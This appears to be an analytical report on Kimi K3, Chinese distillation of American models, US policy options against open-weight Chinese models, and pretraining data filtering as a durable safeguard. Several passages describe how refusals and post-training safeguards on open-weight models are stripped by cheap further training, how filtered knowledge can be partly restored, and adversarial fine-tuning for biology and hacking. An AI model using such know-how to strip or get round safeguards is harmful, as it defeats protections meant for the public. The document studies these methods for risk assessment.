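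*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable's outputs. Researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time to use them. Fable had been out for only days when the US government made Anthropic suspend it on 12 June, and access returned on 1 July, about two weeks before K3's launch. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers attributed K3's improvement to its own technical innovations. Moonshot told Chinese media that the improvement came from changes to the model's architecture.

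K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found this in a significant share of its answers. This is good evidence that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but it doesn't show that the text came from Fable. It could have come from an older Claude model or from conversations posted online.

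There is more evidence that Chinese developers distil American models in general. In February Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, all Chinese, of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, 3.4 million of them for Moonshot. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted further attempts by several Chinese developers, and OpenAI linked an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning partly to people associated with Moonshot. That month the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA publicly described the distillation as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's and OpenAI's account records, and both companies compete with Moonshot. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents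 and found that distilling American models had become common in Chinese industry (Khaleej Times, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*).

Distillation supplies only a small part of a model's training data. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion tokens, or less than 0.05% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. Distilled answers matter more late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or write code and a small set of good examples can greatly change its behaviour. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), therefore expects action against distillation to affect updates to existing models first.

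### Why terms of service are a weak defence

American developers' terms of service prohibit customers from training competing models on the outputs. To enforce these terms, a developer must first notice the distillation, which can be hard when it is spread over many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 each, which is normal for a programmer who uses Claude every day. The developer must then identify who is behind the accounts, which is difficult because distillers use false names and proxy networks that hide where requests come from.

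The usual penalty for breaking Anthropic's terms is suspension, and a suspended distiller can open another account. Damages for breach of contract would be hard to collect through an American court, because Moonshot's assets are mostly in China. Copyright is unlikely to help, because a model rather than a person wrote the answers. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. Even a successful suit would not remove what K3 had learned, and the people who downloaded it never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

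Developers have better defences in the services they run, where they can limit each account's queries, verify customers and hide the step-by-step reasoning that makes the best training material. Since April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have also shared information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These measures make distillation harder but cannot prevent it while the models remain on sale to the public.

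At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials also warned Chinese regulators that some of the collection might amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting on actual theft, but made no concrete commitment.

### The options in Washington and the case against them

Two years earlier, NTIA had advised the US government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them. It recommended measuring how long open models took to match closed ones, deciding what evidence would justify action, and restricting access if the risks grew. It also warned that such evidence might appear only after somebody had built or released a dangerous model.

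Officials were discussing restrictions well before K3. The Hindustan Times, citing Axios, reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department discussed blacklisting several Chinese laboratories and circulated draft supply-chain rules against Chinese open models. Other officials considered a security warning and an order letting American companies host these models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for failures. Advisers who feared that regulation would slow American AI blocked the draft rules, but some of those advisers had left by the time K3 appeared.

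In July 2026 the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries debated stronger measures. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, lists the options as sanctions, a trade blacklist, a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the developers, and limits on which models federal agencies could use. On 23 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

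OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to the same account. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies, both planning to go public, would persuade the White House and lock in their market position. The executives lobbied privately, arguing that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in his first post on X, and an alliance that Nvidia had launched for open security tools grew to more than 230 members.

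Several people alleged commercial motives. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the biggest closed-model companies wanted the government to remove their open competitors. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power. This applies to both sides, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Google rent them computers. OpenAI replied that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment.

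The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American open models more competitive. People in the industry expected no hard measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's planned September visit. In The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, a source close to the government predicts gradual pressure through purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public campaigns. The intelligence agencies' September warning and the October federal order against DeepSeek, described earlier, fit that prediction.

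The best statement of the security case is a joint report published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. The committees say that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) gave away GLM-5.3, a model that could build complete cyberattacks about as well as one Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone could strip out GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees also worry that companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into products without disclosing its origin. CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

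Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. Hugging Face says that open models can outperform commercial ones in cyber defence, and The Decoder argues that an American ban would do little about the threat. These arguments are strong against a ban meant to stop hackers, who will ignore it and can get the model elsewhere, but weaker against limits on what runs inside a power station or government office. There, the concern is that the model itself might hide a flaw or leave out a safeguard.

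### Whom each proposal reaches

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to stop foreigners using Fable, the company could not check every customer's nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. A similar order could not shut down Kimi K3 after its weights became public on 27 July. Each of the proposals instead puts pressure on people or organizations connected to the model.

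| Proposal | Moonshot | US cloud host | US company using K3 | Person at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklist (Entity List) | Needs a licence, likely refused, for US goods, software and technology | May not supply these to Moonshot | The same | Can still download the weights |
| Financial sanctions | Loses American partners | Cannot sign the hosting agreement | Cannot pay Moonshot; a free download may be exempt | A free download may be exempt |
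| Ban on cloud dealings | Loses income from US hosts | Must stop, at least where it needs a contract | Must run K3 itself or look abroad | Loses the easiest way to use K3 |
| Liability for hosts | Loses some hosting income | Must guarantee security or stop | Has fewer hosts to choose from | The same |
| Purchasing rules | Loses some customers | Must keep K3 out of government work | Affected if it supplies the government | Not affected |
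| Security warning | Suffers in reputation | Free to ignore it | Free to ignore it, but lawyers and insurers may not | Free to ignore it |

The blacklist mainly limits what others may send to a listed company, as The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) explains, although the *Hindustan Times* says that American companies would probably also need a licence to use a blacklisted laboratory's technology. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August while on the list, which is strong evidence that a listing does not prevent open releases. The administration has also hesitated to use the list. An official committee approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but the Commerce Department held back, reportedly to avoid provoking Beijing.

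Sanctions normally bar Americans from any business with the target. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, thinks that downloading free weights might count as receiving "information", which US law exempts. Courts have not settled this. The argument is weaker for large hosts of K3, because its licence requires them to sign a contract and share revenue, which is plainly a transaction. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, a large American host could not sign that contract, and the licence would forbid it to sell K3 without one. GLM-5.2 carries the permissive MIT licence, so its hosts have no such contract for sanctions to block.

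Making hosts liable would deter them as much through fear of lawsuits as through actual claims. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough legal risk to make regulated companies avoid Chinese models. He warned that frightening off the big cloud companies would "drive startups to sketchier providers". Under such a rule, a hospital or a bank would probably give up K3, while a start-up might move to a less careful host.

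Purchasing rules are easier to enforce, because suppliers want government contracts. The House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and keeping federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Their investigation also shows that such a rule might extend to American products built on Chinese models. Anysphere, the American developer of the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one of Moonshot's, so a contractor whose programmers use Cursor might have to find out whether it contains a Chinese model.

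### The memory a model needs

A computer must hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. The memory required is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one. At 4 bits, or half a byte, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, partly because Moonshot stores some parts of the model at higher precision, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* details.

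| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | What can run it | Is a cloud host necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.5 gigabytes | An ordinary laptop | No |
| 70 billion | 35 gigabytes | A home computer with two powerful graphics cards | No |
| 400 billion | 200 gigabytes | A server, or an expensive workstation | For most people |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | A data-centre server with several specialised chips | For nearly everyone |

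These figures leave out the extra memory a model uses while it runs. The largest consumer graphics cards have 32 gigabytes, so a hobbyist would need 49 of them just to store K3. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough memory but costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so someone could in principle keep the file on a disk and load the roughly 52 gigabytes each token needs. A fast disk that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take around five seconds per token, or about an hour for a 500-word answer. K3 always reasons before it answers, which would add many more hours.

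Most individuals who want to use K3 therefore depend on a host, so a rule that binds hosts would affect them even if it didn't apply to them directly. The same rule would not constrain the use of a 7-billion-parameter model, because people can run it on their own computers. Regulating hosts has the most effect on the largest models and stops having any at about the size a good home computer can run. Most private downloads are of models far smaller than that.

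Even for K3, a rule for American hosts would cover only some of the companies that can run it. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that Alibaba's cloud division and a platform built on Huawei chips had already adapted their systems to run the model. An American could still rent K3 from a foreign host unless the government also found a way to block that.

Distillation also makes restrictions on K3's hosts less effective. Anyone with access to K3 can use its answers to train a smaller model that runs on a home computer, as DeepSeek did with R1. If home-sized models still catch up with the leading models within a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, restricting K3's hosts would delay private users' access to similar capabilities by about a year.

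### Chips as a lever on the next model

The administration's most concrete action since the summer has been a rule on computing power. The US already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in other countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department now requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and operators already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

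The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of top speed, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and take roughly 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A fine-tuning run of 10²³ operations would take about four days. The rule therefore limits the pretraining of large new models much more than the adaptation of existing ones.

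A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power. Reuters also reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, originally expected in November, had been delayed, and one source said it might slip into 2027. The model was probably running late before the rule took effect, so the rule is unlikely to have caused the whole delay.

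Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than their rivals do, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been building systems on Huawei's chips. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, and Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to such controls later. Scarce chips may also give Moonshot more reason to publish weights, because it lacks the computers to serve all its customers and needs other companies to host its models.

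Congress may go further. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December the last of the necessary committee leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. One would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. Another would require a way to track chips after export, and the third would limit sales of chipmaking equipment. Both houses still have to pass the package, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign that removed an earlier chip measure from the annual defence bill.

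### China's own controls

Beijing has more direct power over Moonshot than Washington does, and has begun to use it. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed adding advanced AI models to its list of controlled exports. The draft's thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. The controls would not cover access through a website or an API, so a Chinese company could sell a powerful model to foreigners as a service but might need permission to give them the weights.

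While the ministry considers the final list, exporters must register before they license the listed technologies abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that what counts as exporting a model is less clear than what counts as exporting a metal. The interim system did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

Developers have nonetheless changed what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities. The timing suggests that the proposal influenced them, though reports of attacks using open models may also have done so. People who downloaded K3 in July still have a version from before Moonshot's change.

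## Filtering training data so that safety survives release

Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights, so every copy has the reduction, including those on private computers. Few other safety measures work this way. An output filter runs only on the developer's service, and someone who holds the weights can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. But if a model never learned something, no copy has that knowledge unless someone teaches it.

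Pretraining data filtering removes chosen material before a model trains on it. LAION did something similar when it removed links to abuse images from its dataset, but developers can also filter out lawful material, such as research that might help someone make a biological weapon. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that knowledge is hard to remove later.

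### The Deep Ignorance experiments

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), first released in August 2025, tested whether the effects of filtering training data last. The researchers, from EleutherAI (the group behind the Pile dataset), the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from all of the text, and others from versions without material related to biological threats.

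The full filter had two steps. A program searched each document for terms from a specialist vocabulary list, and about 92% of documents contained too few to need a closer look. A small language model then judged the rest, so that a public health notice mentioning pathogens could stay. This second step used about 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 specialised chips. But for most of the training text, the team skipped the second step and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total, because it preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous text.

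The team measured the effect with harmless questions about weapons-relevant biology. The unfiltered model answered about half of the four-option questions correctly, where guessing would get a quarter right. The filtered models did worse, and scored no better than chance on a version that did not let them choose from a list. Their scores on general tests did not fall, but those tests cover abilities unrelated to biology, so they don't show that a filtered model would be as useful to a biologist as an unfiltered one.

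The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner, and some stopped working even when the further training had nothing to do with biology. A hobbyist who adapts a model for a harmless purpose could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident, but would not teach a filtered model the missing subject.

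Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of further training can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, since a harmless research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create, which a government could afford but few hobbyists could.

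A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models answered well. An AI agent that can search the web might therefore find what the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal signals when it detects a forbidden subject, kept filtered models from using the passages. But no model withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

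This weakness matters more now than when the team ran the experiments. O'Brien (2026) writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that in 2025 he assumed people who already had the relevant documents would gain little from a model. Although he knows how to program, he now gets a great deal of help from AI agents that program for him. He worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" and that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution.

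Filtering also seems better at keeping out knowledge than at preventing behaviour. Models trained without toxic text do not reliably resist attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because abuse requires no precise facts, whereas scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the documents.

### Later experiments

Most later work supports the main result. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites their study among the evidence that undoing a filter takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added later.

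The same paper describes a less certain case, Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Its developers excluded some viral genomes from its training data. Researchers found that further training on those genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities, which can serve both medicine and weapons. But nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so it is unclear how much protection the filter had given.

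In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by repeatedly making a model worse at medical text during pretraining. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The method somewhat reduced performance on the material the model was meant to keep, though this trade-off improved as models grew.

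OpenAI got a less encouraging result from gpt-oss, the open-weight language models it released in August 2025. It had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the larger gpt-oss model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model without that reduction. O'Brien finds this hard to reconcile with his own results and similar ones from Anthropic. One possible explanation is that halving the text left plenty to learn from, whereas his team tried to remove nearly all of it. OpenAI also compared two different models, so other differences between them may have hidden the effect of the reduction.

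Researchers still do not know which abilities filtering can prevent or how to filter accurately across the web's many languages. Each experiment is expensive because it requires training a model from scratch.

### Testing what others could make of a model

A developer that publishes weights also needs to know what other people could turn the model into. Testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests measures only the published version. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore trained private copies to be as dangerous as it could make them. It assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

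OpenAI first removed the model's refusals, then trained it to improve at biology and hacking. The altered model beat o3, one of OpenAI's best hosted models at the time, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. On tests designed with SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It did worse than o3 at hacking, and no model succeeded at the simulated network attacks without hints.

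Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk that open models already posed, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated the risk from those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they also did not try pretraining gpt-oss further on the filtered documents, which might have made it more dangerous.

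Comparing a model with those already available can also miss a gradual rise to dangerous capabilities, because each release may be only slightly more capable than the last. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk too. A year after gpt-oss, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the model that the House committees said could build complete cyberattacks.

### What open-weight developers have done since

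Tests like OpenAI's remain uncommon. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, recommended them for the most capable open models. Under the framework, developers can publish a model if even its altered versions would pose acceptable risk. They should restrict or stage the release of riskier models, and suspend release if a model crosses a red line.

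Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then more widely through an API, and finally as published weights. This gave defenders a head start, but the safeguards were still easy to remove afterwards.

Kimi K3 went through government testing before Moonshot published its weights. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, beating GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking in June. Moonshot then reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company's in-house test measured how often models could find and exploit software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives most of the results, and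 ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* adds the figure for GLM-5.3.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's filtering reduced the score by about a tenth. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, so on this test the K3 copies people downloaded in July are less dangerous than the new filtered model. An attacker has little reason to undo the filtering when DeepSeek's open model already scores higher. O'Brien calls the results "pretty weak".

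Moonshot's experiment also provides little evidence about pretraining filtering. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as O'Brien and colleagues' models, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with more training. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from the later training text and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning. Anything K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was already in the weights by then.

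### Useful science, determined holders and other developers

Dual-use knowledge is hard to filter because people who need it for good purposes lose it too. A programmer has to understand a software flaw to fix it, and Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure old, neglected systems. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem but consider filtering safer while later safeguards remain weak. They found that a developer can teach a model the removed material fairly efficiently, though an attacker would need a lot of compute to do so. A company could therefore publish a filtered model and host a complete one for trusted laboratories. This would not help a laboratory that chose open weights because it could not send its data to a host.

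A model with good general chemistry and reasoning might also reconstruct what the filter removed, as readers of O'Brien's posts objected. His team's models were small and weak by current standards, so their lack of the filtered knowledge is poor evidence against this objection.

Filters can remove political ideas as easily as dangerous science. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use safety techniques, warns that filtering lets developers suppress chosen facts or viewpoints, and that filtering a public dataset can affect other developers' models without their knowledge. This is a reason to define narrowly and publicly what a filter removes, especially if a government requires it.

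Most private holders of a model could not easily restore what a filter removed, because they lack the material and often the skill. But they may not need to, since a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download, as Z.ai and Concordia AI point out. A large model's size offers some protection, because few people can run K3.1 Pro at home, let alone retrain it.

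A developer's filter also has no effect on its competitors' models. Özcan and colleagues note that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Someone looking for the filtered-out knowledge could choose another model from the same hub or keep an older one. Filtering therefore protects the public much better if most leading open-weight developers do it.

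### Who could require filtering

None of the laws described earlier explicitly requires developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of their training data. The EU's Code of Practice comes close by encouraging open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release. In California, a large developer that promises filtering in its safety framework must keep that promise, but it need not make one. Regulators could instead require a model to withstand a set amount of hostile training before release. Developers could then use filtering, DETER or something better, though regulators would have to keep raising the amount as training became cheaper.

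Customers have less reason to insist on filtering. A hospital may want a model that knows virology, and it would bear little of the harm if a stranger misused another copy. A government that funds an open model has a stronger interest in filtering, because it is responsible for public safety, and it could make filtering a condition of the grant.

China's proposed export controls may also encourage filtering. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software vulnerabilities. When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro a week after the proposal, it had already trained versions with and without the data cuts, so it probably started before the ministry published the draft, although it may have known what was coming.

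### Whether outsiders can check

Testing a published model does not show outsiders what its developer removed. At the launch, Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check Moonshot's figures until the weights came out. Outsiders can now run hacking tests on the released model, but they cannot confirm the size of the reduction because Moonshot has not published the weights of the version without the cuts.

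They could also measure how quickly a model regains an ability under further training. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, further training quickly removed safeguards added after pretraining, while gaps left by filtering persisted. A model that relearns a subject almost immediately had probably learned it before. Running this test on a model as large as K3.1 Pro takes a data centre, so a government institute is better placed to do it than a volunteer.

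The training data is harder to check. The EU's public summary asks providers how they removed illegal content, which doesn't cover legal material such as virology papers. EleutherAI's models are easier to examine because the team released them with its code. A company could publish its filter in the same way, and sharing it would save smaller developers work. Publishing the removed documents would be stronger proof but would also give readers a collection of dangerous material. A confidential audit would be safer. The EU's AI Office can already ask providers for documentation and access to their models, and it could ask to compare the filtered and unfiltered versions if the developer had kept both.
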